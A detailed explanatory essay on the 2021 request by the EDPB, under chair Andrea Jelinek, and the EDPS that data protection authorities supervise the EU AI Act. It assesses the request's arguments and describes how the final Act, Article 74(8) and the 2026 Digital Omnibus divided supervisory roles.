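# Andrea Jelinek and the case for data protection authorities as supervisors of AI under the EU AI Act

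## What did the EDPB under Andrea Jelinek ask for in 2021?

In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, jointly asked lawmakers to make data protection authorities (DPAs) the national supervisors of the AI Act, the law on artificial intelligence that the European Commission had proposed in April. DPAs are the independent national bodies that enforce data protection law. The Board brings together the DPAs of the EU countries, and the EDPS's office is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Andrea Jelinek, an Austrian jurist and former police official, was the Board's first chair, from 2018 to 2023.

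Jelinek came to data protection from the interior ministry. *Andrea Jelinek*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists a doctorate in law, legal posts at the ministry specialising in asylum and immigration, and her appointment in 2003 as the first woman to head a police commissioner's office in Vienna. She ran the Vienna foreign police from October 2010 to June 2011 and became head of the Austrian Data Protection Authority on 1 January 2014. In February 2018 she became chair of the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory group of European data protection authorities. When the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, began to apply that May, the EDPB replaced the working party and Jelinek stayed on as chair. Anu Talus, head of the Finnish authority, succeeded her in May 2023.

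The Board's members are the EDPS and the head of one DPA from each EU country. Under the GDPR, they elect the chair from among themselves and decide by simple majority unless the regulation requires a larger one. The chair cannot adopt a position alone, so readers can infer little about Jelinek's own views from her signature on an opinion the Board adopted.

The Board can issue a binding decision when national authorities disagree over a cross-border GDPR case, but it can only advise on new legislation. Its annual report for 2021 (EDPB, 2022) lists both Binding Decision 01/2021, on a dispute over an Irish draft decision, and the joint opinion on the AI Act. The Commission had requested that opinion on 22 April 2021, the day after it presented its proposal. It did so because a few of the proposed rules, chiefly those on live facial recognition by police, rested on the EU treaty article about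 personal data. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then had to agree on the text of the law, but neither was obliged to follow the advice.

### The Commission's proposal and its Article 59

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) was modelled on EU product-safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer of machinery or toys has to show that the product meets set requirements and put the CE marking on it, and can then sell it throughout the EU. Public authorities monitor the market and act against unsafe products. The Commission wanted to treat AI systems in much the same way, with duties that increased with the risk.

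The Commission's proposal would ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities. High-risk AI systems could be sold if they met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems would face only transparency duties, and the rest almost no duties. The high-risk class included AI safety components in products that already need an outside check. It also included stand-alone systems listed in Annex III that mainly threaten fundamental rights, such as tools for policing, border control or judging creditworthiness. Providers would check their own compliance before sale for nearly all the Annex III systems. The Commission planned to address the risks of self-checking through strong enforcement afterwards, which made the choice of enforcer important.

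Article 59 of the proposal let each country decide what kind of body would supervise AI. Every government had to name one or more "national competent authorities" and pick one of them as its national supervisory authority. Governments could use existing regulators, and the Commission estimated that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time posts, depending on what was already in place. Article 59 also required staff to understand AI and the data behind it, know the relevant standards and law, and be able to assess health and safety risks and questions of fundamental rights.

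The national supervisory authority would have had enforcement powers under the proposal. Article 59(2) provided that it "shall act as notifying authority and market surveillance authority" unless a country had organisational and administrative reasons to name more than one authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the private bodies that certify products. A market surveillance authority checks systems that are already on sale or in use. It would have had full access to a provider's training, validation and testing data, and to the source code where it needed this to judge compliance. It could have ordered a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

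Article 63 set out large exceptions to the default. The authorities that already oversee products such as medical devices or machinery would also supervise the AI in them. Financial supervisors would supervise the AI of the institutions they regulate, and the EDPS would supervise that of the EU's own bodies. For biometric identification by police, and for the other law enforcement, migration and asylum systems in Annex III, each country could choose either its DPA or the authority that supervises the police, immigration or asylum service concerned.

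A DPA that its government did not choose as a supervisor would still have had a role. Article 64 gave any public body that enforces fundamental rights law a right to see the documentation of Annex III systems where its own mandate required it. If the documentation was not enough to establish whether a breach had occurred, that body could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. DPAs also had a place in regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments for new systems, whenever personal data was involved. But another authority would have run the technical test and ordered the system off the market.

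### The wording of the request

In *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, adopted on 18 June 2021, the EDPB and EDPS concluded that DPAs "should be designated as the national supervisory authorities pursuant to Article 59". They state this in paragraph 48, after a short argument about expertise, consistency and overlap with the GDPR, and repeat it almost word for word in the executive summary.

The sentence is unclear about who should designate the DPAs. Parliament and the Council could have named the DPAs in Article 59, which would have bound every country, or they could have left the article alone and let each government choose its DPA under it. The opinion went to the lawmakers, which favours the first reading, but the phrase "pursuant to Article 59" fits the second at least as well. The two bodies proposed no replacement text for the article.

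The two bodies also did not ask lawmakers to remove the exceptions for products and for finance. If lawmakers had granted the full request, a DPA would have led the national system and supervised most of the stand-alone systems in Annex III, but specialist regulators would still have supervised the AI in a lift or a bank. The two bodies went further on policing. They wrote that independent authorities had to oversee compliance with the rules on live facial recognition, whatever governments decided about Article 59, and that a clause mentioning DPAs only as one option was not enough.

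Later accounts of the Board's position often use the term "market surveillance authorities", but the request that DPAs take on that role, in those words, dates from July 2024, more than a year after Jelinek had left the chair. Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities* reports it as a claim that DPAs are best placed for certain specific cases. By then, the final Act had dropped the 2021 draft's "national supervisory authority". Under Recital 153, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, each country must instead name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority.

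The two requests are mostly the same in practice, because the role named in 2021 included market surveillance by default. The 2021 role was wider, since it also included the notifying function and the country's seat on a new European AI board, but it did not guarantee that the DPA would handle market surveillance. A government with organisational reasons for splitting the work could have made its DPA the national supervisory authority, given market surveillance to a telecoms or product-safety regulator, and still have complied with the wording of paragraph 48. The 2024 wording closes that gap by naming the market surveillance role, which carries the powers.

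### Independence, the AI board and a single contact point

In the joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS also asked for supervisors that are "completely independent in the performance of their tasks", the standard that already applies to DPAs. The proposal required only that national authorities be organised so as to safeguard the "objectivity and impartiality" of their work. The two institutions objected in particular to the national supervisory authority's duty to report the results of market surveillance to the Commission. A DPA in charge of police AI could have had to report in this way, possibly through another national body, which they thought incompatible with its independence. They also welcomed the plan to have the EDPS supervise AI in the EU institutions, but asked for a clearer description of that role and more staff and money for it.

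The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the Commission would dominate the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board. Under the Commission's draft, the Commission would chair the board, convene its meetings and prepare the agenda, and the members could adopt rules of procedure only with the Commission's consent. The board would advise and assist the Commission but have no enforcement powers. The EDPB and the EDPS wanted a body with a clear legal status that was free of political influence and could act on its own initiative. They asked that the board be able to propose changes to the lists of AI techniques and high-risk systems, on which the scope of the whole law depended, and that the Commission consult it before changing either list. They also suggested the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency as an observer.

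This request is connected to paragraph 48 in a way the two bodies did not spell out. Under the draft, the AI board would consist of the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the EDPS, while the EDPB consists of the heads of the national DPAs and the EDPS. If every country had made its DPA the national supervisory authority, nearly the same people would have sat on both boards. Together, the two requests would have moved a good deal of influence over the AI Act from the Commission to the data protection authorities as a group. The text supports seeing this either as desirable, given the authorities' independence, or as an institution asking for a larger remit.

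The last request concerned AI systems sold across borders. The EDPB and the EDPS suggested a single point of contact for each system, for both companies and the people affected. Where an organisation was active in more than half of the EU countries, the AI board could name one national authority to enforce the law on that system. The GDPR's one-stop-shop similarly has a lead authority handle a company's cross-border cases, but the lead is determined by the location of the company's main establishment, not chosen by a board. Paragraph 48 also mentions a single contact point, but only for operations on personal data that fall under both laws, and it would have resulted from the same authority enforcing both.

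All this takes up about three of the opinion's 22 pages. The rest deals with banned uses, outside checks of high-risk systems before sale, certification and the relationship with existing data protection law. The two bodies called their opinion a preliminary analysis. On 18 November 2021, the EDPB adopted a statement on the Commission's digital proposals as a whole, including the AI regulation. The law firm Allen & Overy summarised the statement in *EDPB warns of potential negative impacts on privacy and data protection*.

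### Jelinek's own words

When the opinion came out, Jelinek spoke about facial recognition and social scoring rather than the role of DPAs. The press release of 21 June 2021, the EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), contains one quotation, which she shared with Wiewiórowski. They said that remote biometric identification in public places "means the end of anonymity in those places". They called for a precautionary approach, starting with a general ban on facial recognition in publicly accessible areas, and for a ban on every type of social scoring. The request about DPAs comes further down, as part of the two institutions' position, without a quotation. Press coverage had the same priorities. Fortune (2021) presented the message to lawmakers as a call for the EU to rein AI in broadly and soon, and quoted the pair on facial recognition.

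Jelinek gave several interviews as her term ended in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. One was for a Euractiv podcast episode, which Metacast's *The first five years of the GDPR* (2023) dates to 5 May. Euractiv described it as a conversation about five years of GDPR enforcement, the harmonisation still to be done, and the challenge that systems like ChatGPT pose for data protection. In the IAPP's summary of the episode, *Jelinek reflects on time as EDPB chair*, she also looks ahead to the data protection problems that AI would bring. She talked to Global Data Review about the one-stop-shop, the planned framework for data transfers to the United States, and the differences between national procedural laws. None of these published summaries mentions who should supervise AI.

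No detailed statement by Jelinek herself in favour of DPAs as AI supervisors is known, so the case for them has to be judged on what the Board and the EDPS wrote. The nearest known remark concerns the Board's ambitions in general. At the launch of the Board's annual report for 2022, Jelinek said that it had changed substantially since 2018 and now did more than ensure the consistent application of data protection law. It would "help shape Europe's digital future", as quoted in EFDPO's *Launch of the 2022 Annual Activity Report of the EDPB*. That ambition is compatible with seeking to supervise AI, but it isn't an argument for giving DPAs the role.

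## Why did the EDPB want data protection authorities to supervise AI, and how strong is the case?

In paragraphs 45 to 50 of their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS gave three reasons for choosing DPAs: they already had relevant expertise, a single authority would keep the AI Act consistent with the GDPR, and EU law requires independent authorities to oversee compliance with rules on personal data. These reasons support different conclusions. Expertise would make a DPA a good candidate for the job. Consistency is a reason not to split the job between two bodies. The independence requirement would rule out some of the other candidates, but only for work involving personal data.

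### What DPAs know about AI

In 2021 DPAs were already applying data protection law to AI systems that handled personal data. The EDPB and EDPS inferred that DPAs had, "to some extent", the knowledge that the draft Act required of a national supervisory authority. They listed an understanding of AI and data, familiarity with fundamental rights, and experience in judging the risks that new technology poses to those rights. They left out two other requirements of Article 59, knowledge of health and safety risks and knowledge of technical standards, which are the areas where a product-safety regulator would be strongest.

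The best-known example of a DPA acting on AI came two years later, at the end of March 2023, when the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI took the chatbot offline there and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over the use of their conversations for training. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU until February 2024, so no lead authority could handle the matter for all countries. The EDPB therefore set up a taskforce, which its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes. The taskforce's members drew up a common questionnaire and looked at the accuracy of the data, transparency, fairness and people's ability to use their rights, all of which are GDPR questions. The Italian case is good evidence that a DPA can act quickly against a new AI product, but weak evidence that it could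 test the product's resistance to attack or check it against a technical standard.

Joanna Mazur, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, concludes in *What should be the role of DPAs* that DPAs across the EU are well suited to overseeing high-risk AI systems. Mazur finds that most of them have enforced data protection rules in cases about automated decision-making, which might involve a person asking why a computer refused them a loan. In October 2025, for example, the Austrian authority decided a case about a person's right to know whether an automated decision had been made and the logic behind it. This experience is useful for overseeing many of the stand-alone systems in Annex III, which rank, score or select people. It is less useful for checking what providers must do before a system is used, such as documenting its design and making it suitably accurate and secure against cyberattacks.

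Matthias Schmidl has headed Jelinek's former authority, the Austrian data protection authority (DSB), since January 2024. In its *Newsletter der österreichischen Datenschutzbehörde Nr. 1/2026* (2026), he wrote that market surveillance is completely different from protecting fundamental rights, and that he expected the new work to differ fundamentally from what the authority had done so far.

The EDPB and EDPS had a similar worry in 2021 about the EDPS itself. Three paragraphs before their argument about expertise, they asked how it could carry out the tasks that general EU law gives to market surveillance authorities, which include physical and laboratory checks on product samples. They warned that the new work might endanger the EDPS's existing duties unless lawmakers clarified it. They did not raise the same doubt about the national DPAs, although the draft would have given most of them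 the same kind of work.

The draft's exceptions for products and finance partly answer this objection, because they left DPAs mostly with the systems in Annex III. But Annex III also included safety components for road traffic and for the supply of water, gas and electricity, where DPAs have little to offer. The argument from expertise is convincing for recruitment, credit, welfare and policing, and would have been more accurate if the two bodies had limited it to those fields.

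DPAs can also train their staff in AI. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an October 2025 training course on AI auditing for 50 participants from 24 countries, at which staff of the French authority and the EDPS presented their experience of auditing AI models. The Board also published an outside expert's report on how to evaluate bias in AI systems. But a telecoms or product safety regulator can train its staff too, though they would need to learn about fundamental rights instead.

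### Staff and money

The Austrian authority also illustrates the resource problem. Its budget was €5.7 million in 2024 and €6.1 million in 2025, and was due to fall to €5.9 million in 2026, according to the DSB's *Newsletter der österreichischen Datenschutzbehörde Nr. 2/2025* (2025). It kept its 51 full-time equivalent posts, but because of rising costs, the 2026 budget was lower in real terms than the 2024 one. From July 2025 it could not replace most of its roughly 20 administrative trainees.

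The authority responded by giving priority to complaints, because the law obliges it to handle them. It now opens investigations on its own initiative only if it has a concrete suspicion of a serious breach. It also shortened its telephone hours, answers written legal questions by referring people to its website, and sends staff to the EDPB's working groups only when the topic is very important to Austria. These choices would be a problem for an AI supervisor, because market surveillance depends on inspections that nobody has requested. People rejected by a faulty system often do not know that it exists, so they cannot complain about it. An authority with too few staff and a legal duty to answer complaints will tend to cut unrequested inspections first.

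In its 2025 activity report (*Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*), the DSB says it cannot take on its new tasks without more staff, particularly people with technical training. Article 74(8) of the final Act requires Austria to give it some of this work anyway. In a debate on 8 July 2026 in the Nationalrat, the lower house of Austria's parliament, a Social Democrat said that the party would have liked more money for data protection but that the budget did not allow everything. Another speaker accused the government of adding tasks while starving the authority of funds.

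Austria may be an extreme case. The privacy organisation noyb, which announced a complaint to the European Commission about the cuts, calls Austria's authority extremely underfunded by EU standards. Germany reportedly spends about twice as much per head on its DPAs.

In *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA*, noyb bases the complaint on Article 52(4) of the GDPR, which requires governments to give DPAs the resources they need.

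Any other AI supervisor, such as a telecoms regulator, would also need engineers and money, so a shortage of funds does not by itself count against DPAs. The objection is stronger where a government assigns the task without new money, because the same staff must then handle both AI inspections and data protection complaints. In *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*, an article for the European Institute of Public Administration, Elpida Longinidou accepts that the GDPR and the AI Act share principles such as transparency and fairness and that their supervisors need similar knowledge. But she warns that DPAs already have many tasks and few resources, and that combining the roles could blur the line between the two laws.

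### One authority for two laws

The EDPB and EDPS argued that a single authority would prevent contradictory decisions and give companies one contact point. They expected most AI systems covered by the Act to process personal data, so the GDPR would apply to them as well, and two regulators could interpret the rules differently for the same system. They gave no figures for how many systems would process personal data, but the claim is plausible for those listed in Annex III, since a system cannot rank applicants or assess borrowers without data about them.

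Suppose, for example, that a company sells software that ranks CVs, a use that Annex III treats as high-risk. The company trained the software on old job applications and fears that it gives people from ethnic minorities lower scores than equally qualified applicants. To find out, the company has to compare scores by ethnic origin, so it adds that information to a set of old applications. The GDPR forbids the use of sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, health and religion, unless an exception applies.

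An AI regulator would begin with Article 10 of the draft Act, which required providers to examine their data for possible bias. Article 10(5) let them use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they took safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The regulator would probably approve of the company's finding and correcting the gap in the scores, and might have objected if the company had not run the test.

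A DPA would begin with the applicants, who sent their CVs to get a job, not to help test software. It would ask whether the company had a legal ground for reusing the CVs, whether it had told the applicants, and whether a smaller or artificial data set would have been enough. If the answers were unsatisfactory, it could order the company to stop and erase the data. The AI regulator would then be accepting the software because of a test that the DPA considers unlawful, and the company could not repeat that test after the next software update.

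The draft's wording made such a conflict more likely. The EDPB and EDPS pointed out that, according to a recital, the Act gave no general legal ground for processing personal data, yet Article 10(5) said that providers "may process" sensitive data. An AI regulator could read the article as permission, while a DPA could read it as adding safeguards to processing that the GDPR must already allow. The DSB wrote in its 2026 newsletter that the AI Act is in principle not a legal basis for processing under the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate Article 4a on using sensitive data to counter bias.

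A single authority would have to choose one reading, and could tell the company in advance which data it may use. That would help the company and probably also the applicants, who have an interest in both privacy and a fair ranking. But the authority would still have to apply both laws, and a court could overturn its reading of either.

The two regulators can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. Suppose an employer buys the software and lets it reject applicants without anyone looking at their CVs. The employer may be breaking the GDPR even if the software meets every requirement of the AI Act. The EDPB and EDPS noted that the user of an AI system, not its provider, is usually responsible under data protection law, and that a CE marking does not make the processing lawful. Even a single authority would have to take two decisions, one about the provider's product and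 one about the employer's conduct.

Combining the roles also has a drawback. If an authority has advised a company on how to test for bias, it may be reluctant to condemn the same test when an applicant complains. The two bodies recognised this problem with regulatory sandboxes and asked for guidance on how an authority could both supervise a company and advise it in detail, but they did not discuss the problem in connection with their own request.

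If every overlap with the GDPR required a single authority, DPAs would have to enforce much of the EU's digital legislation. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, count 171 EU digital laws, enforced by 315 bodies with 597 overlapping mandates. TikTok's recommender system, for example, falls under the GDPR, the AI Act and two other laws. The EDPB has instead dealt with other overlaps through guidance. In 2025 it issued guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, in which it stressed consultation between the authorities involved.

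Guidance takes time, however. The EDPB's report for 2025 lists joint guidelines with the Commission on the AI Act and data protection law as work in progress, more than four years after the joint opinion. Until they are finished, a company with a problem like the one in the CV example has to compare the two authorities' views itself. The consistency argument therefore supports close cooperation in every case, and a single authority where the same question often arises under both laws.

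### Uneven enforcement of the GDPR

The EDPB and EDPS also claimed that DPAs would make enforcement more uniform between countries. Their enforcement of the GDPR gives reason to doubt this. According to Zenner and Koomen, the German authorities issued 416 fines in 2024, the Spanish authority 281 and the Italian authority 140, while a dozen EU countries issued fewer than ten each. Zenner and Koomen also criticise the Irish authority, which is the lead supervisor for most of the large American platforms, for dismissing 99.93 per cent of complaints without a substantive decision.

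The figures for 2025 in the EDPB's report vary just as much. The averages in the last column follow from the other two.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.47 million | about €900 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | about €96,000 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | about €5.8 million |
| Austria | 58 | €0.15 million | about €2,500 |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | about €133 million |

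Ireland and France together imposed almost nine-tenths of the total. Some of this variation arises because countries differ in size, Germany has many regional authorities, and Ireland deals with some of the world's largest companies. An authority may also prefer a reprimand or an order to a fine. The numbers therefore do not prove that two DPAs would treat the same case differently, but they give reason to doubt that having the same type of authority in every country leads to the same enforcement.

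DPAs already have a system for working together. In 2025 their one-stop-shop procedures produced 572 final decisions, up from 485 in 2024. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in either year, which it attributes to growing consensus. That may be right, but authorities could also be avoiding formal disputes. Naming DPAs as AI supervisors would not have extended the EDPB's power to settle GDPR disputes to the AI Act, so lawmakers would have had to create a similar power there. DPAs would still have started with habits of cooperation that a mixture of ministries, telecoms regulators and new agencies would have had to build. This advantage is modest and falls well short of the harmonisation that the two bodies promised.

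### Independence

Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU make rules on protecting personal data. Both that article and Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights require independent authorities to oversee compliance with such rules. The EDPB and EDPS therefore argued that any part of the AI Act based on Article 16 needed an independent supervisor. The draft did not guarantee one for police use of live facial recognition, because it let governments choose an alternative to the data protection authority.

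The two bodies were right that approval in advance cannot replace continuing supervision. The draft required a judge or an independent administrative authority to approve each use of live facial recognition in advance, except in urgent cases. The Commission could have cited this as independent control, but a judge who approves one operation does not check how the police carried it out, look for unapproved uses or investigate complaints.

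But their argument covers only a small part of the Act. The draft rested mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market and does not require independent authorities. The EDPB and EDPS themselves noted that only the extra restrictions on biometric data could count as based on Article 16. The requirements for CV-ranking software had no such basis, so a government could have put a department of its economics ministry in charge of them without violating Article 16.

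A broader reading of Article 16 would add little to the case for DPAs. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that the article is a suitable legal basis when data protection is an essential aim or component of a law, and one could argue that this is true of the AI Act as a whole. But DPAs would supervise the processing of applicants' data under the GDPR whoever enforced the AI Act, so the independent control that the Treaty demands would already exist. The Treaty also does not require the independent authority to be a DPA, so a new AI agency with the same guarantees could qualify.

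The EDPB and EDPS respected this limit in paragraph 49, where they applied the Treaty argument only "insofar as" the draft contained rules based on Article 16. In paragraph 46, they recommended complete independence in the supervision of all AI systems as a matter of policy. This makes most sense where the state itself uses AI, for instance to assess asylum seekers or welfare claimants, since a ministry should not supervise its own software. Political pressure can also affect the supervision of companies. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 while the United States was threatening tariffs. They propose an EU enforcement agency as the remedy, not a larger role for DPAs.

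Legal independence also does not protect an authority's budget. No minister can give the Austrian authority instructions, but parliament decides how many people it can employ, and without technical staff it could not examine a police force's facial recognition system.

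## How did the final AI Act divide supervision?

Under the final AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, Parliament and the Council let each government choose its own authorities instead of making DPAs the general supervisors of AI. The Act restricts that choice for banks, policing, border control and the courts, and names the EDPS as supervisor of the EU's own institutions.

### The rules in order

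Under the general rule in Article 70, each country chooses its own notifying and market surveillance authorities, and names one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. A government may pick its DPA, a telecoms regulator or a new agency.

Article 70 also requires the authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias, whereas the draft mentioned only objectivity and impartiality. But it has no rules on who appoints the head of an authority, how long that person serves or when a minister can dismiss them. This falls well short of the complete independence in every field that the EDPB and the EDPS had asked for.

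The European Commission's *Article 74*, an online edition of the amended text, lists the exceptions. For AI in products such as medical devices, the authority that already supervises the product normally supervises the AI too. Under Article 74(6), financial supervisors normally supervise the high-risk systems of banks and other regulated financial institutions if those systems are directly connected with a financial service. A government may choose a different authority in "appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination. The Commission defended this arrangement in 2021, arguing that banking law already partly regulates such systems through its rules on banks' internal governance.

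Article 74(8) is the only rule that favours national DPAs. It covers all systems listed in points 6 to 8 of Annex III, which deal with law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems used in those areas. Governments must assign supervision of these systems to either a DPA or another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice.

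Article 74(9) makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for EU institutions, bodies and agencies, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026), an address to a European Parliament working group, Wiewiórowski recalled that many early commentators took this as a hint to national governments. He said governments often chose differently, mainly because of the scope of "the market" they had to supervise.

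A DPA that its government did not choose as a supervisor under the Act still has rights under Article 77, as do equality bodies and other public authorities that enforce fundamental rights law. The 2024 version gave them much the same access to documentation and technical tests of Annex III systems as the Commission had proposed in 2021. DPAs also keep all their powers under data protection law. Wiewiórowski pointed out that these powers extend to AI systems that the Act does not class as high-risk.

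### Four cases

If a police force uses face recognition to compare images of a robber with a database of photographs, the system falls under point 1 of Annex III. Because the purpose is law enforcement, the supervisor must be the data protection authority (DPA) or a body that meets the same conditions. If the government has chosen another body, the DPA still supervises the use of the photographs under the Law Enforcement Directive, so two authorities deal with the same system.

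Article 74 has no special rule for recruitment, so when a private employer buys software to rank CVs, supervision falls to whichever authority the government named under Article 70. The DPA can act on the applicants' data under the GDPR and can get the software's documentation through Article 77, but it cannot order the software off the market under the AI Act unless it is also the market surveillance authority. Of the four cases, the 2021 request would have made the most difference in this one.

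When a bank uses AI to score a loan applicant, the financial supervisor oversees that use. If the bank belongs to the euro area's common supervision system, the national authority should also report anything relevant to the bank's soundness to the European Central Bank. The same bank's CV-screening software probably falls outside Article 74(6), because hiring staff is not directly connected with providing a financial service. A rejected borrower who wants to know how the AI produced the score can still complain to the DPA under the GDPR.

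If Frontex, the EU's border agency, used a tool to assess the risk posed by people arriving at the border, the EDPS would supervise that use as both market surveillance authority and data protection authority. If a national border guard used the same tool, its country's authority under Article 74(8) would be responsible.

None of these authorities can enforce the main high-risk requirements yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed these requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

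### The alternative to a DPA in policing

Article 63(5) of the 2021 proposal had already let governments choose between the DPA and the authority that supervised the police, immigration or asylum service concerned. It did not require that authority to be independent, so an inspectorate answering to the interior minister could have qualified.

The final Act keeps the choice, but an authority chosen under the second option must now meet the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive. It must act with complete independence, take no instructions, and have its own staff and the resources to do its work. Its members serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the requirements of the job. An existing police oversight body can still become the AI supervisor, but only if it meets these conditions.

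Lawmakers also widened the rule, which in the 2021 version covered biometric identification by police and points 6 and 7 of Annex III. Article 74(8) adds biometric systems used in border management, justice and democracy, as well as point 8, on courts and elections. It also forbids market surveillance from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

Under the final Act, DPAs are still only one of two options for supervisor, but both options are now independent. This answers most of the objection in paragraph 50 of the joint opinion, where the EDPB and EDPS complained that the draft did not guarantee independent control. For live facial recognition in public places, Article 5 also requires police to notify both the market surveillance authority and the DPA of each use.

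The two bodies' objection to having to report to the Commission still applies to the final Act, but with less force. Article 74(2) requires market surveillance authorities to report every year on the use of prohibited practices and the measures they took, and to pass on information relevant to competition law. This duty is narrower than the one in the draft, which required regular reports on the outcomes of market surveillance in general. A yearly report also does not let the Commission tell an authority how to decide a case.

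### Parliament, the Council and the question of influence

The structure of Article 70 comes largely from the Council. In its December 2022 position, the Council replaced the national supervisory authority with at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. For AI systems used in policing, migration and justice, it kept the Commission's proposal for supervision by either the DPA or the body already supervising the service that uses them.

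Parliament's June 2023 position kept the national supervisory authority but did not reserve the role for DPAs. In *AI Act and GDPR*, an analysis of that version, the Warsaw legal researcher Hajduk noted that member states would choose the authority. He expected this to leave unclear boundaries with the DPAs and to produce authorities that would approach the Act from the perspective of their original field. On policing, Parliament was closer to the joint opinion, as it wanted the DPA to be the only possible market surveillance authority.

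The final Article 74(8) looks like a compromise between the two positions, since governments can still choose the supervisor, as the Council wanted, but must choose an independent one. This result fits paragraph 50 well, but there is too little evidence to credit the EDPB with it. A recital of the Act mentions the joint opinion that the two bodies delivered on 18 June 2021, as recitals routinely do after a formal consultation, but does not link any provision to it. Parliament may have taken its position on policing from the opinion or reached it independently. Neither Parliament nor the Council followed the EDPB on its larger request.

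### The EDPS as AI supervisor

The EDPS got the role that the Commission had planned for it. In 2021, the EDPB and EDPS had asked for more resources and clearer powers. In particular, they asked whether the EDPS would be a full market surveillance authority under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks.

The final Act mostly settles the question about powers. Article 74(1) applies the general market surveillance law to AI systems, so that every reference to a product in that law includes them. Article 74(9) makes the EDPS a market surveillance authority without limiting its powers. Article 74(5) lets authorities do some inspections and sample checks remotely, which suits software better than the laboratory tests that had worried the two bodies. Under Article 100, the EDPS can fine an EU institution up to €1.5 million for using a prohibited system.

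In his address of 4 March 2026, Wiewiórowski described several roles his office now combines. As market surveillance authority, it checks the AI systems that EU institutions use. As a notified body, it assesses certain high-risk systems, chiefly those for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, before the institutions can use them. It is still the institutions' data protection authority, and it must follow the Act when it uses AI itself.

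These roles can conflict. If the EDPS approves a face recognition system for an EU agency and the system later proves faulty, it has to investigate a product it certified. National authorities under Article 74(8) have the same problem, because Article 43 makes them the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities put into service.

To keep its AI and data protection work apart, the EDPS set up an AI unit under Sonia Perez Romero that is organisationally independent of the data protection staff. Some of the unit's staff came from other units, and the EDPS recruited others with the European Parliament's help in the budget procedure. The EDPS is also considering new rules of procedure for how the two sides cooperate and share confidential information. Its list of fundamental rights authorities for the EU institutions includes the European Ombudsman, the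 authority for European political parties, and the EDPS itself in its capacity as data protection authority, so one part of the EDPS can ask another for documents.

This arrangement weakens the argument for a single authority. The EDPB and the EDPS had promised one contact point and consistent decisions. The EU institutions do have one supervisor for both laws, but that supervisor found it necessary to separate the teams, so an institution may still have to explain the same system to two groups of officials. However, the teams share a head who can settle disagreements between them, which a DPA and a telecoms regulator do not.

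The EDPS's early work was mostly preparation. Before the bans on certain AI practices began to apply on 2 February 2025, it wrote to the institutions and asked them to look for prohibited systems, stop using any they found and report back. They reported none, which is only partly reassuring because the institutions were checking themselves. During 2025 the office also built a network of AI contacts across the institutions and worked with them to map systems that might count as high-risk. Participation was voluntary. These systems were most concentrated in employment and in the area of freedom, security and justice, which includes policing and borders. EDPS staff also made study visits to Frontex and Europol, the EU's police agency.

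The EDPS also started a pilot for a regulatory sandbox, partly to find out whether it had the technical and human capacity to run a real one, which the Act makes optional. Wiewiórowski told the working group that the answer would come in the following months. Nearly five years after the joint opinion asked for resources, the office had more staff but did not yet know whether it had enough to run a sandbox.

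### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in the summer of 2026. It moved part of supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The AI Office already supervised general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models that chatbots run on.

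Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same group. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These platforms and search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act.

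The first group has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

- AI in products covered by Annex I;
- safety components of critical infrastructure;
- systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The third exception applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) is only about finance. If this condition is read literally, the exception would never cover police and border authorities, so the condition presumably applies only to the financial institutions.

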